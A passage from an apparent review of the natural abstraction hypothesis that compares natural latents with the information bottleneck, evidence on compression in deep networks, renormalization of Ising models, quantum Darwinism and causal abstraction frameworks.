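The second term is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the closest one that fits the diagram, which is how Wentworth and Lorell measure mediation error. The weight γ plays a similar role to β. As γ goes to infinity, the mediation error must go to zero, and the problem becomes Wyner's common information.

The first term contains the redundancy errors. The identity that splits I(X1,X2;T) into the mutual information of the observables and the three errors turns the objective into

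I(X1;X2) + I(T;X1|X2) + I(T;X2|X1) + (γ − 1)·I(X1;X2|T).

At γ = 2, this objective equals the sum of the three errors of a stochastic natural latent, plus a constant. A stochastic natural latent with total error at most ε therefore exists if and only if some T brings the objective to within ε of the mutual information. In the noisy-copy pair, the ordinary bottleneck's solution at β = 2 has a total error of 0.41 bits, compared with 0.34 for the hidden bit and 0.53 for a constant latent. The identity also holds for more than two observables, but with different weights.

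As an optimization problem, the search for an approximate stochastic natural latent is a special case of a method that Friedman and colleagues published in 2001. They also used diagrams with KL errors, as Wentworth and Lorell do. However, Friedman's group wanted to design clustering methods, for which the best T at a given tradeoff between compression and preserved information is useful whether its errors are large or small. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems show that when the errors are small, a mediator must determine every redundant latent, which is not apparent from the optimization problem itself.

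Another variant of the bottleneck bears on Wentworth's hope that abstractions take an exponential form. Piran, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2020), in *The Dual Information Bottleneck*, point out that the ordinary bottleneck does not preserve this form. Its prediction P(Y|t) averages the predictions for the values of X that t groups together, and an average of distributions of exponential form generally does not have that form. They swap the two arguments of the KL divergence, which replaces the ordinary average with a geometric one, and the summaries then keep the exponential form and the original features at every β. But the data must have exponential form to begin with, which is what Wentworth wanted to derive.

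### Do deep networks compress?

The natural abstraction hypothesis needs more than a definition of good summaries because it is also a claim about what minds learn. In 2015, Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky made a similar claim about deep networks, which pass an input X through a series of layers, each computed from the one before. They proposed that training pushes every layer towards the bottleneck curve, with the correct label as the target.

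Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested this on small networks. Each input was one of the 4,096 possible 12-bit patterns, and the label followed a rule that is unchanged by rotations of a sphere. These rotations sort the patterns into 64 groups, and a network only needs to know a pattern's group to predict its label. They trained 50 networks from different random starting points and sorted each neuron's activity into 30 bins to estimate I(X;T) and I(T;Y) for each layer.

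Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that training had two phases. For the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the thousands of passes that followed, they slowly lost information about the input and ended up very close to the bottleneck curve. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase to random noise in training and believed this phase was largely responsible for how well the networks generalized to new inputs. They concluded that deep learning finds approximate minimal sufficient statistics.

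The 50 networks followed similar paths and ended at nearby points, but this doesn't show that they learned the same concepts, because a point on the plot gives only the amount of information a layer holds, not which information. If an input contains two independent bits and the target is both of them, a summary that keeps only the first bit sits at the same point as one that keeps only the second. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby noted that many different layers correspond to the same optimal representation. The researchers also chose the label that every network was trained to predict. Agreement about that label is weaker evidence for natural abstractions than agreement about something the networks were not trained to predict.

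Andrew Saxe and colleagues challenged the findings in 2018. The original networks used the tanh function, which flattens out at both ends. As the weights grow during training, the neurons' activity piles up near the two extremes and fills fewer bins, which lowers the estimated information. When Saxe and colleagues retrained the same network with ReLU, which doesn't level off for large inputs, it performed about as well and showed no compression. They also built a simple linear network that generalized without compressing. *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020) recounts that their ReLU networks still entered the noisy phase of training, so noise could not be the cause of compression.

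According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), the response to Saxe and colleagues included the remark that they "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". A deeper problem affected both sides. An ordinary network is a deterministic function, and with a function like tanh it can store the entire input in tiny variations of its activity. For continuous inputs, I(X;T) is then infinite, and for a finite set of inputs it almost always equals the full entropy of the input, whatever the network has learned. The true value did not change during training, so the curves that both sides had plotted were products of the binning.

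Goldfeld, Polyanskiy and others dealt with this by adding noise to every neuron, which makes the information finite and dependent on what the network learns. Their networks compressed because inputs with the same label moved closer together until the noise blurred them together. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) includes a small network that compresses even though its activation function doesn't level off, contrary to what Saxe and colleagues had claimed. In networks without noise, the binned estimate turned out to measure this clustering, so the 2017 experiment had found a real geometric effect rather than a loss of information.

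Later results were mixed. According to *Information Bottleneck*, a 2020 review by Bernhard Geiger covered 21 studies, of which six found compression, six did not and nine had mixed results. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that ReLU networks sometimes compress and sometimes don't. In *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications*, Alomrani (2021) also objects that some highly accurate networks are invertible, so none of their layers can lose any information about the input. This objection doesn't depend on estimates of information.

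Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoid the infinite values by using neurons that are either on or off. The mutual information between a layer and the input is then the layer's entropy, but even this is hard to estimate from a limited sample. With 10,000 images, the estimate is reliable only for layers of up to about ten neurons, and for much larger layers it levels off at log₂ 10,000 regardless of the true entropy. This makes many earlier results unreliable.

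Staying within the reliable range, they trained 375 networks on four data sets. In most cases, the information about the input had fallen by at least a quarter from its peak by the end of training. In one layer trained on handwritten digits, it fell to just over log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, which suggests that the layer had reduced the images to about ten patterns, one for each digit. This is the clearest evidence so far that compression happens late in training. But the networks that compressed more did not consistently generalize better, which undermines the idea that compression explains generalization. The networks were small and used an unusual type of neuron, so the results don't settle what happens in large ones.

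*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two phases do occur in large language models. It followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training, taking the preceding text as X and the text that follows as Y. The model's representations first gained information about both, then lost information about the preceding text, moving towards what the paper calls the bound. Smaller models had difficulty compressing. Across several model families, models closer to the bound tended to score higher on standard tests.

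Conklin and colleagues use the line I(X;T) = I(T;Y) as their bound, which they acknowledge is looser than the true bottleneck curve. By the identities above, a model's distance from this line is the redundancy error I(T;X|Y), so a model near it holds little information about the preceding text that the following text does not also provide. This is encouraging for the redundant information hypothesis, but a constant representation also lies on the line, and in the noisy-copy pair only a constant does. A model can also approach the line without mediating between past and future. The estimates depend on approximations, such as replacing the whole preceding text with its last few words. Conklin and colleagues also found that each model compresses differently, probably because of differences in training data and methods.

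The wider dispute remains open. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) summarizes studies in which networks generalize well without clear compression and others in which they compress but generalize badly. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites evidence that even the late layers of language models retain much more information than an optimal bottleneck would.

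## Comparison with renormalization in physics

Users of the information bottleneck have to choose what counts as relevant. For physicists studying large systems, the standard choice is whatever affects behaviour at large distances. **Renormalization**, which Leo Kadanoff and Kenneth Wilson developed in the 1960s and 1970s to explain phase transitions, is a procedure for finding it. Physicists average out the finest detail of a system, work out the law that the remaining variables obey, and repeat these steps on each result. Wentworth's abstractions also keep what matters far away and drop the rest.

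### Thinning out a chain of spins

The Ising model is the standard example. Each site holds a spin, a tiny magnet that points up (+1) or down (−1), and neighbouring spins tend to agree. In one dimension the spins form a chain, and the probability of a configuration is proportional to

exp( K·(s1·s2 + s2·s3 + s3·s4 + …) ).

The coupling K is the strength of neighbours' tendency to agree, relative to the temperature, so a large K means a cold system. At K = 1, neighbours agree 88% of the time.

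Replacing a detailed description with one that has fewer variables is called coarse-graining. Here we can do it by removing every other spin. The spin s2 interacts only with s1 and s3. Summing over its two possible values gives a factor of 2·cosh(2K) if s1 and s3 agree, and 2 if they disagree. A direct coupling K′ between s1 and s3 would have the same effect, provided that

K′ = ½ ln cosh(2K).

The thinned chain is therefore another Ising chain, with a weaker coupling. Starting from K = 1, the first step gives 0.66, and further steps bring the coupling close to zero:

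| Original distance between remaining neighbours | Coupling | Bits that neighbours share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.009 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 0.0001 |

Ignoring some spins doesn't change the correlations among the others, so the last row also shows how little two spins 16 places apart in the original chain share. The spin chain is the noisy-copy chain in different notation, with a flip probability of 0.1 corresponding to K ≈ 1.1.

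Physicists call the sequence of couplings a flow, and they call a coupling that the procedure leaves unchanged a fixed point. The chain's two fixed points are K = 0, where the spins are independent, and infinite K (a temperature of absolute zero), where all the spins agree.

Near a fixed point, a quantity is **relevant** if it grows from one step to the next and **irrelevant** if it shrinks. Near K = 0, each step roughly squares the coupling, so a small coupling is irrelevant. Near infinite K, each step roughly doubles the chance that neighbours disagree, so that chance is relevant. At K = 10, about one pair of neighbours in 500 million disagrees, but about thirty steps make the coupling negligible. So at any temperature above absolute zero, a spin in the chain carries almost no information about spins that are far enough away.

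### A magnet that stays magnetized

On a large square grid, where each spin has four neighbours, most spins point the same way below a critical temperature, which corresponds to K ≈ 0.44. Without an outside magnetic field, the majority is equally likely to point up or down, and spins at any distance carry information about which way it points. At K = 1, two spins on the grid share 0.99 bits however far apart they are, whereas two spins in the chain share only a ten-thousandth of a bit at a distance of 16.

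The difference comes from how many disagreements between neighbours are needed to reverse a group of spins. In a chain, a single disagreement can reverse every spin beyond it. Reversing a patch of the grid requires disagreements all along its edge, and these rapidly become less likely as the patch grows.

The sign of the magnetization is very nearly a natural latent for two distant spins. Given the sign, the spins are almost independent, and the mediation error vanishes as the distance grows. At K = 1, one spin leaves 0.005 bits of uncertainty about the sign. Closer to the critical temperature, at K = 0.5, one spin leaves 0.26 bits, but a large block of spins leaves almost none.

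### Information relevant far away

An early post by Wentworth, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, defines abstraction in similar terms. Each low-level variable has a set of others that count as nearby. A summary of a variable must keep all the information that the variable carries about those that are not nearby, after averaging over the nearby ones. For example, an astronomer predicting the sun's path can treat another star as a point, because only the star's total mass and centre of mass matter at that distance.

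This definition and renormalization agree for the two magnets. In the chain, nothing about a spin matters far away, and the coupling flows to zero. On the cold grid, the sign matters everywhere, and the flow leads to a state in which all spins point the same way.

Natural abstractions and renormalization give different results at the critical temperature. There, the correlation between two spins is proportional to distance to the power −1/4, so it falls only to a tenth when the distance grows 10,000-fold. The information shared by distant spins still tends to zero, so *The Telephone Theorem*, which describes only what survives in the limit, would give a constant. Physicists regard magnetization as the most relevant quantity at this temperature because its correlations fade most slowly with distance. Renormalization ranks quantities by how fast they fade, which also suits quantities of limited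 range, such as a gear's speed.

Renormalization also produces a law for the coarse variables, with parameters such as the coupling K′, and tracks how that law changes with scale. Wentworth and Lorell's theory has nothing that corresponds to this flow. A natural latent is a variable that takes a value in each case, such as the sign of a particular magnet's magnetization, whereas the quantities that physicists classify as relevant or irrelevant are often parameters of the law.

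The two fit together if the agent doesn't know the parameters. If the K of a chain is unknown, two distant stretches of the chain each give a good estimate of it. K is then approximately a natural latent, just as a coin's bias is, even though distant spins give no information about each other once we know K.

Nemenman's *Renormalizing complex models* describes a 2013 method by Benjamin Machta and colleagues that counts a parameter as relevant if one can still infer it from coarse-grained data. In a chain of spins with K = 1, 10,000 neighbouring pairs determine K to within about 2%. But spins 16 places apart agree 50.6% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from coin tosses with only 10,000 pairs. So whether K is redundant depends on whether one observes full stretches of the chain or widely spaced spins.

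### Choosing the coarse variables by mutual information

Removing every other spin works well in a chain, but on a grid it creates direct interactions between distant spins, and the law governing the remaining spins soon becomes unmanageable. Kadanoff instead replaced each block of spins with a single spin that follows the majority. This was a good guess, but for a less familiar system there may be no obvious guess.

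*Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group* (Koch-Janusz and Ringel, 2017) gives a criterion for choosing coarse variables, so they no longer have to be guessed. Koch-Janusz and Ringel divide the system into a small region V, a buffer around it, and the environment E beyond the buffer. The coarse variable H summarizes V, and they choose the H of a given size that maximizes I(H;E), its mutual information with the environment. The buffer keeps H from recording the purely local detail that V shares with its immediate neighbours.

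Koch-Janusz and Ringel used three small neural networks. Two learned the probability distributions from samples, and the third adjusted H. For a 2×2 block of the Ising grid and an H of one bit, the network gave all four spins equal weight, which is Kadanoff's block spin. They then repeated the procedure up to four times on grids of 128×128 spins. Grids that started below the critical temperature became more ordered, and grids that started above it became less ordered. This divergence let them locate the critical temperature to within 1%.

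The dimer model was a harder test. A dimer covers two adjacent sites of a grid, and every site belongs to exactly one dimer. At large scales the right variables are the horizontal and vertical components of something like an electric field, which physicists had found through a mathematical mapping. The network extracted these components from raw samples without the mapping. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added pairs of spins that were strongly coupled to each other and to nothing else. The network did not extract these spins, despite their regular pattern, because they carried no information about distant parts of the system.

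Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, explain why the method works. It is a limit of the information bottleneck, with V as the data and E as the target, in which β goes to infinity while the number of values H can take stays fixed. They solved the bottleneck for systems at a critical point, on a long cylinder with a wide buffer. The best H depends on V only through the quantity that is most relevant under renormalization. For the Ising model, this is the magnetization of the region's edge. A numerical solution for a cylinder only three spins in circumference matched the prediction closely.

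H carries no information until β exceeds 1/ε², where ε is the factor by which the leading correlation shrinks across the buffer. The same formula gives the threshold for the noisy-copy pair, with 0.8 in place of ε. For the critical Ising grid with a buffer three times as long as the cylinder's circumference, ε² is about 0.009, so the threshold is about 110. As β increases further, H starts to track additional features, each at its own threshold.

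Osborne (2013) gave an earlier information-theoretic version of renormalization, which discards the features of a system's state that imprecise instruments can't resolve. Which features count as relevant therefore depends on the observer's instruments. Wentworth prefers distance as the criterion because he wants abstractions to be a property of the world more than of the observer.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel's criterion, which predates Wentworth and Lorell's paper by eight years, is very close to a search for natural latents. As with the bottleneck, each extra bit that H shares with E reduces the mediation error by one bit, and for a function of V with a given entropy it reduces the redundancy error by one bit too. Among functions with the same entropy, the one that maximizes I(H;E) therefore minimizes both errors. It is the closest approximation to a natural latent of V and E that fits in the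 allotted number of bits. However, the physicist chooses the number of bits, whereas the conditions for a natural latent determine its content. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also did not prove anything about whether another agent's summary must contain H, which Wentworth and Lorell's theorems address.

The dimer results also bear on claim 1b, that the pool of abstractions is roughly discrete. The two field components are equally important at large scales, so a mixture of them is as good as either one. When Koch-Janusz and Ringel allowed two coarse variables, the network found the vertical component and the sum of the two. Another learner could use the horizontal and vertical components instead. Natural latents don't determine which pair to use, because they are unique only up to relabelling, and each pair can be calculated from the other.

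### Two meanings of universality

Universality means that many materials follow the same large-scale law. For example, fluids and certain magnets at their critical points have power laws with the same exponents, although their molecules have little in common. Their microscopic laws differ only in irrelevant quantities, so renormalization takes both to the same fixed point.

Universality in physics means that different materials share the same critical exponents, while in the natural abstraction hypothesis it means that many kinds of mind share the same concepts. Neither claim implies the other. A fluid and a magnet can share exponents even if nobody studies them, and two observers of the magnet might still describe it differently. Many kinds of mind could also share the concept of the Moon, which is a single object rather than a class of materials with a common law.

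Soares thought Wentworth had left open the question of why the world so often allows small summaries. Physical universality helps with this question. For some systems, renormalization explains that almost everything in the microscopic law is irrelevant to large-scale behavior.

But Nemenman points out that this explanation depends on a lot of prior knowledge. N variables can interact in roughly 2^N ways. Physicists first reduce these to a handful by assuming, for instance, that only neighbours interact and that every pair of neighbours has the same coupling. Renormalization then picks out the few of these that matter, and Nemenman thinks the first reduction may be much harder and more important. With recordings from neurons or measurements of gene activity, nobody knows in advance which variables are neighbours.

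Serena Bradde and William Bialek avoid using distances by averaging out the combinations of variables that vary least. Nemenman reports some encouraging results on neural and financial data. However, the method assumes the data are nearly normally distributed, and it still has to exclude most possible interactions in advance.

Wentworth depends on similar knowledge. When Lang, Chan and Jenner objected that his definitions depend on the choice of variables, he answered that physics is local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world. One of the reviewers was sceptical because a physicist might describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it, a reasonable but non-local description.

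The success of renormalization supports Wentworth here, at least for gears and gases. It helps less with concepts that aren't tied to a place. Another reader of the review asked how redundancy could account for the number three, since you can't tell from any single object in a group of three how many there are.

### Quantum Darwinism and hydrodynamic variables

The former student of Zurek who commented on the review drew two comparisons with physics. The first was with quantum Darwinism, which explains how observers come to agree about a quantum object.

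Suppose an object can be in state 0, in state 1, or in a superposition of both. Particles of light and air interact with it, and in the ideal case each of a thousand particles ends up in a state that matches 0 or 1. Anyone who measures a few of these particles learns whether the value is 0 or 1, and someone who measures different ones gets the same answer. Detecting the superposition would require measuring the object and all thousand particles together, which nobody can do in practice. Observers can therefore agree on the value 0 or 1, but not on the superposition.

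In this ideal case the value is an exact natural latent for the measured records, because each record determines it and nothing else correlates them. The commenter also pointed to work by Xiao-Liang Qi and Daniel Ranard on quantum Markov blankets, which he thought played a very similar role to the blankets in Wentworth's theory. The commenter's own research uses redundant records in separate regions of space to define the branches of a quantum state.

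Quantum Darwinism is the nearest precedent in physics for the convergence claim, because it is partly meant to explain why different observers agree. But it shows only that the same information is available to everyone. The commenter said that the variables he identifies by redundancy need not interest any cognitive system. A theory of shared concepts also has to explain why minds would use those variables.

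His second comparison was with hydrodynamic variables, such as the density, temperature and velocity of a fluid at each point. These have closed equations of motion, meaning that their present values are enough to predict their future values, apart from random noise. Most variables don't have this property. For example, to predict the path of one molecule, you need to know about the molecules it will hit, the ones those will hit, and so on. The remaining molecular detail is about as random as it can be given the hydrodynamic variables, so you don't need to simulate it.

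As Jenner understood him, Wentworth chose not to define abstractions by predictability, and his criterion and predictability can give different answers. Today's headline is in every copy of a newspaper, so it is a natural latent for the copies, but it doesn't predict tomorrow's headline. The temperature along a copper bar obeys a closed equation, so its present values predict its later ones, but differences in temperature don't last. In an insulated bar one metre long, the difference between the ends shrinks by nearly two thirds every quarter of an hour, and by the next day only the total energy still carries information about the bar's initial state. Applied to successive moments, the telephone theorem would keep only the total energy, which doesn't show which end is hot.

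This counts against the infinite limit more than against natural latents. Two neighbouring pieces of the hot end both reveal its temperature, so a theory that allows finite errors can include that temperature. Wentworth's theory leaves out predictability, so it also applies to things without dynamics, such as patches of a photograph. But it doesn't explain why people find temperature so useful for forecasting.

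### Renormalization and neural networks

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose using renormalization to understand the inside of neural networks. They want a guarantee that, given a coarse description of a network, changes to the detail it leaves out can alter a chosen behaviour only slightly. They call this separation of scales. It would need the coarse variables at each level to act as sufficient summaries for the next, finer level, which resembles mediation. They don't require the coarse variables to be recoverable from separate parts of the network, as redundancy would.

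The main difficulty is that networks have no obvious equivalent of distance. In image generators that work by removing noise, the noise level is a natural candidate, because coarse features such as the overall composition survive more noise than textures do. Language models have several candidates, including text length, and these need not be equivalent.

Interpretability tools impose their own scales. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. With more features available, a single "scientist" feature may split into separate ones for Einstein and Turing. Greenspan and colleagues compare this to a renormalization flow in which quantities that look the same at a coarse resolution separate at a finer one.

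Greenspan and colleagues also discuss a version of universality for networks that is closer to Wentworth's. Within a family of models, the important features and their ranking should not change wildly when the data, the random starting point or the architecture changes slightly. This is a claim about learners, though a much narrower one than convergence across most minds. They say there is no fundamental reason why networks must have the fixed points that would make it true, and they expect a rich analogy with physics rather than a strict correspondence.

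The proposal is a research plan whose toy model and general-purpose tool are still to be built, so it isn't yet evidence for either kind of universality. It also warns about quantities that physicists call dangerously irrelevant, which shrink with each step of coarse-graining but still have a decisive effect on large-scale behaviour. If networks contain such quantities, a summary that keeps only the features that grow could leave out something important.

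## Comparison with causal abstraction

Renormalization is mainly a way of predicting a system's behavior at large distances. Someone who wants to change the system also needs to know what a given action would do. In the theory of causal abstraction, a coarse causal model is acceptable if it predicts the effects of actions as a detailed model would. The main formal difference from natural abstractions is that a natural latent is defined using only a probability distribution over the observables, which does not determine the effects of actions.

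### Structural causal models

A **structural causal model** has an equation for each variable it explains, giving its value in terms of other variables. The remaining variables, called exogenous, represent outside influences and follow a probability distribution. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gives the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. Each bulb is on with probability ½, daylight comes through the window with probability ½, and the room is lit if at least one of the three provides light.

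An **intervention** replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Judea Pearl writes setting X to x as do(X = x). Seeing that the room is lit raises the chance that the first bulb is on from 50% to 57%. If you light the room yourself with a torch, the chance stays at 50%, because light in the room has no effect on the bulb.

Rubenstein and colleagues also attach a list of allowed interventions to each model. In their example, a person can take out either bulb but can't reach the switch, so the list includes turning a bulb off but not turning one on. The list matters because a coarse model can be right about some interventions and wrong about others.

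### From exact transformation to constructive abstraction

Rubenstein and colleagues call a coarse model an **exact transformation** of a detailed one if two suitable maps connect them. The map τ turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one, and ω turns each allowed intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the coarse one. If X stands for all the detailed variables and Y for all the coarse ones, then for every allowed intervention i,

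P( τ(X) | do(i) ) = P( Y | do(ω(i)) ).

Intervening on the detailed model and then summarizing the result must give the same probabilities as summarizing the intervention and applying it to the coarse model. Every coarse intervention must correspond to some detailed one. If one detailed intervention adds a step to another, their coarse versions must be related in the same way. Otherwise, the coarse model could wrongly imply that taking the second step means undoing the first.

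Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, illustrate the definition with 99 voters and a campaign that can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for every vote. The coarse model has a variable for the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33 people, and one for whether the proposition wins. Suppose the first advertisement alone would bring 20, 15 and 17 yes votes from the three groups. Both models then give 52 yes votes out of 99 and a win. Only interventions on the advertisements are allowed. Forcing one particular person to vote yes has no clear counterpart in the coarse model, because the group's total could still be anything from 1 to 33.

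A sum can fail as a causal variable when its components have different effects. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but trials of diets that changed it gave contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it, so two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects. A sum or average works when every component has the same overall effect. Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) prove that if n causes act linearly on m effects, and each cause's influences on the effects add up to the same number a, then a model with only the average cause and the average effect is an exact transformation of the original model. Beckers and Halpern give the change in the average effect per unit of the average cause as an/m, correcting the 2017 formula, which omits the n.

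Beckers and Halpern think exact transformations are too easy to find. If the exogenous variables have only one possible setting and no interventions are allowed, each model has a single possible state, and any two models are exact transformations of each other. They therefore define a **uniform transformation**, which requires that for every distribution over the detailed model's exogenous variables, some distribution over the coarse model's exogenous variables makes the transformation exact.

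This still leaves too much freedom in the choice of ω. Suppose one model has two bits, X1 and X2, where X2 copies X1 and the only allowed interventions set X1. In another model, the bits have separate equations, and the only allowed interventions set both bits to the same value. If ω translates "set X1 to 1" as "set both bits to 1", each model is a uniform transformation of the other, although they describe different mechanisms. Beckers and Halpern derive ω from τ in their definition of a **τ-abstraction**. A detailed intervention counts as setting a coarse variable to some value only if the coarse states it leaves possible are exactly those with that value. They also require τ to reach every coarse state, so that the coarse model can't contain possibilities that the detailed one lacks.

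In a **strong** τ-abstraction, every intervention on the coarse model has a detailed counterpart, and the two models give matching results for every detailed intervention that ω can translate. The kinetic and potential energy of an object are not a strong abstraction of its mass, height and velocity. Both energies can still take any value after the mass is fixed, so ω translates fixing the mass as no intervention, even though it changes the energies. If we allow only interventions that set mass, height and velocity together, the two energies are a τ-abstraction.

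The last step is **constructive** abstraction, a strong abstraction in which the detailed variables are split into separate groups and each coarse variable is a function of one group. The coarse model omits any variables left over. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most common kind in practice. Zennaro (2022), in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, notes that exact transformations are less restrictive, because one detailed variable can contribute to several coarse ones, as mass does to both energies.

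Scientific models are rarely exact, so Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, allow errors. Given a chosen distance between coarse states, they measure the error as the largest distance between the results of the two routes, across all allowed interventions and settings of the exogenous variables. In their example, the climate pattern El Niño, the detailed model has wind speeds and sea temperatures across a grid of the equatorial Pacific. The coarse model has a single wind variable that affects a single temperature variable, with El Niño as one of its states.

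The worst case can be too strict a test. One could bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but people don't heat rooms that way. Beckers and colleagues therefore also give a version in which the modeller weights the detailed ways of carrying out a coarse intervention by how likely they are. The error is in the units of the modeller's chosen distance. A natural latent's errors are in bits and average over all outcomes, so a rare but serious failure adds little to them.

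### One distribution, two causal models

Two different causal models can produce the shared-bit pair. In the common-cause model, X1 and X2 each copy an outside bit B and add a private bit. In the copying model, X1 consists of two fair bits, and X2 copies the first of them and adds a private bit. Both models give the same joint distribution and the same natural latent, which is the first bit of either observable. No amount of observing X1 and X2 could distinguish the models, but an experiment could.

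| | Common-cause model | Copying model |
|---|---|---|
| Bits that X1 and X2 share | 1 | 1 |
| Exact natural latent | the first bit | the first bit |
| Chance that X2's first bit is 1 after someone sets X1 to (1,0) | 50% | 100% |
| Chance that X1's first bit is 1 after someone sets X2 to (1,0) | 50% | 50% |

Causal abstraction preserves this difference. If we drop the private bits, the coarse common-cause model has two variables that both copy an outside bit, and the coarse copying model has two variables, one of which copies the other. Each coarse model is a τ-abstraction of its own detailed model but not of the other detailed model.

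Natural latents don't capture the difference because mediation has no direction. The diagrams X1 ← Λ → X2, X1 → Λ → X2 and X1 ← Λ ← X2 all impose the same condition on a probability distribution, that X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, so the mediation error is the same for all three. In Wentworth and Lorell's proofs, an arrow describes how a distribution factorizes, not necessarily what causes what.

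An intervention can also destroy a natural latent. Suppose an experimenter overwrites X1 with two fresh random bits half the time, and an observer sees the results without knowing which cases were overwritten. In the copying model, X2 copies whatever bit X1 now has, so the first bit is still an exact natural latent. In the common-cause model, the first bits now agree only 75% of the time, so X1 and X2 share 0.19 bits of information and no exact natural latent exists. Natural latents can therefore reveal causal differences if the distribution includes interventions, but they then depend on where people intervene and how often.

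On the other hand, setting the shared bit in both observables at once has the same result in the two models. This is the sensible kind of intervention for many of Wentworth's examples. A gear is rigid, so nobody can speed up one patch of it and leave the rest alone. With a newspaper headline, by contrast, correcting one copy leaves the others unchanged, while correcting the printing plate changes every copy printed afterwards. The headline is the natural latent of the copies either way, but someone who wants to fix a mistake in it needs to know about the plate. This also matters for claims about minds, because theorems show that agents who perform well under enough changes to their surroundings must have learned a causal model.

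Causal abstraction doesn't require redundancy. For example, the number of yes votes in a group of 33 can be a good coarse variable even though no single ballot reveals it. Neither theory's conditions imply the other's.

### Finding the coarse variable

Beckers and Halpern's definitions apply once someone has supplied a detailed model, a coarse model and a map between them. For any detailed model, there are usually many acceptable choices of coarse model and map. In the voting example, the full list of votes, the three group totals, the overall total and the result alone all allow correct predictions about the advertisements. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they provide no criterion for choosing among exact transformations. Natural latents partly solve that problem, because an exact natural latent, when one exists, is unique up to relabelling.

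However, people working on causal models had already tried to pick out the coarse variable. Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona developed **causal feature learning** in the mid-2010s. They start with a detailed cause X and an effect Y, and put two values of X in the same class if setting X to either one gives the same distribution over Y. The class of x therefore corresponds to

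c(x) = P( Y | do(X = x) ).

This is the formula for the minimal sufficient statistic, P(Y | X = x), with setting X in place of observing it. When X affects Y and nothing else connects them, the formulas agree, and the causal classes are Lehmann and Scheffé's statistic. The formulas can differ when X and Y have a common cause. In the copying model, the causal classes of X1 with respect to X2 are the two values of the shared bit. In the common-cause model, setting X1 doesn't affect X2, so all the values of X1 belong to one class, although observing X1 reveals the shared bit.

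Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona also proved that, apart from exceptional coincidences, the causal classes are unions of the observational ones. Someone who has the minimal sufficient statistic of X for Y therefore seldom needs finer distinctions to choose an intervention on X. The statistic may well preserve distinctions that make no difference to the outcome.

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, use the same idea in the framework of the information bottleneck. They replace the bottleneck's measure of relevance with I_c(Y | do(T)), the number of bits by which setting the summary T reduces uncertainty about Y, and minimize

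I(X;T) − β·I_c(Y | do(T)).

T is only a summary of X, so we have to define what setting T means. Simoes and colleagues define it as setting X to a random one of the values that T stands for. When β is very large and T has as many values as there are causal classes, the solution is exactly Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona's classes.

One simulation by Simoes and colleagues concerns four possible mutations in a mouse gene and the mouse's body mass. The first two mutations each add a little mass and together add a lot, the third weakens their joint effect, and the fourth does nothing. But laboratory mice are heavier than wild ones and less likely to have the fourth mutation, so that mutation is correlated with low mass. The 16 combinations of mutations fall into four causal classes. The method used only observational data, but they had it adjust for the mouse's strain, which amounts to comparing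 mice within each strain and then averaging over strains. With all the weight on causal control, it found the four classes in 95% of runs. The ordinary bottleneck did not find them, because it mixes the strain's influence with that of the mutations.

These methods are close precedents for the idea that a theory should select the coarse variable. They require a chosen cause, a chosen effect, and either experiments or enough causal knowledge to predict the results of experiments. The exact version is as fragile as the minimal sufficient statistic. In a noisy-copy pair where X1 causes X2, it can't simplify X1.

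In the common-cause model, natural latents have one advantage over causal feature learning. The natural latent is the hidden common cause, while causal feature learning gives only a constant when applied to the effect of X1 on X2 or of X2 on X1. A person who sees two thermometers would want the concept of temperature, even though moving the needle of one does not affect the other. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems are meant to show that another agent's concepts must determine the natural latent. Neither Chalupka's group nor Simoes and colleagues set out to show this for the classes they find.

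### Wentworth's early posts and factored spaces

In January 2020, Wentworth reviewed Beckers and Halpern's paper on causal abstraction in a LessWrong post, *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*. His own early posts also start from a causal model, but he uses it only to lay out the variables, and he judges a summary by how much information it keeps about distant variables.

If influence runs only outwards from the summarized variable X, with no common causes, then setting X to x gives the distant variables the same distribution as observing X = x. A summary that passes this test is therefore sufficient for predicting the effects of interventions on X too. The later theory with Lorell applies to any joint distribution, with or without a causal structure, so its theorems are more general but don't guarantee that the summary is sufficient for interventions.

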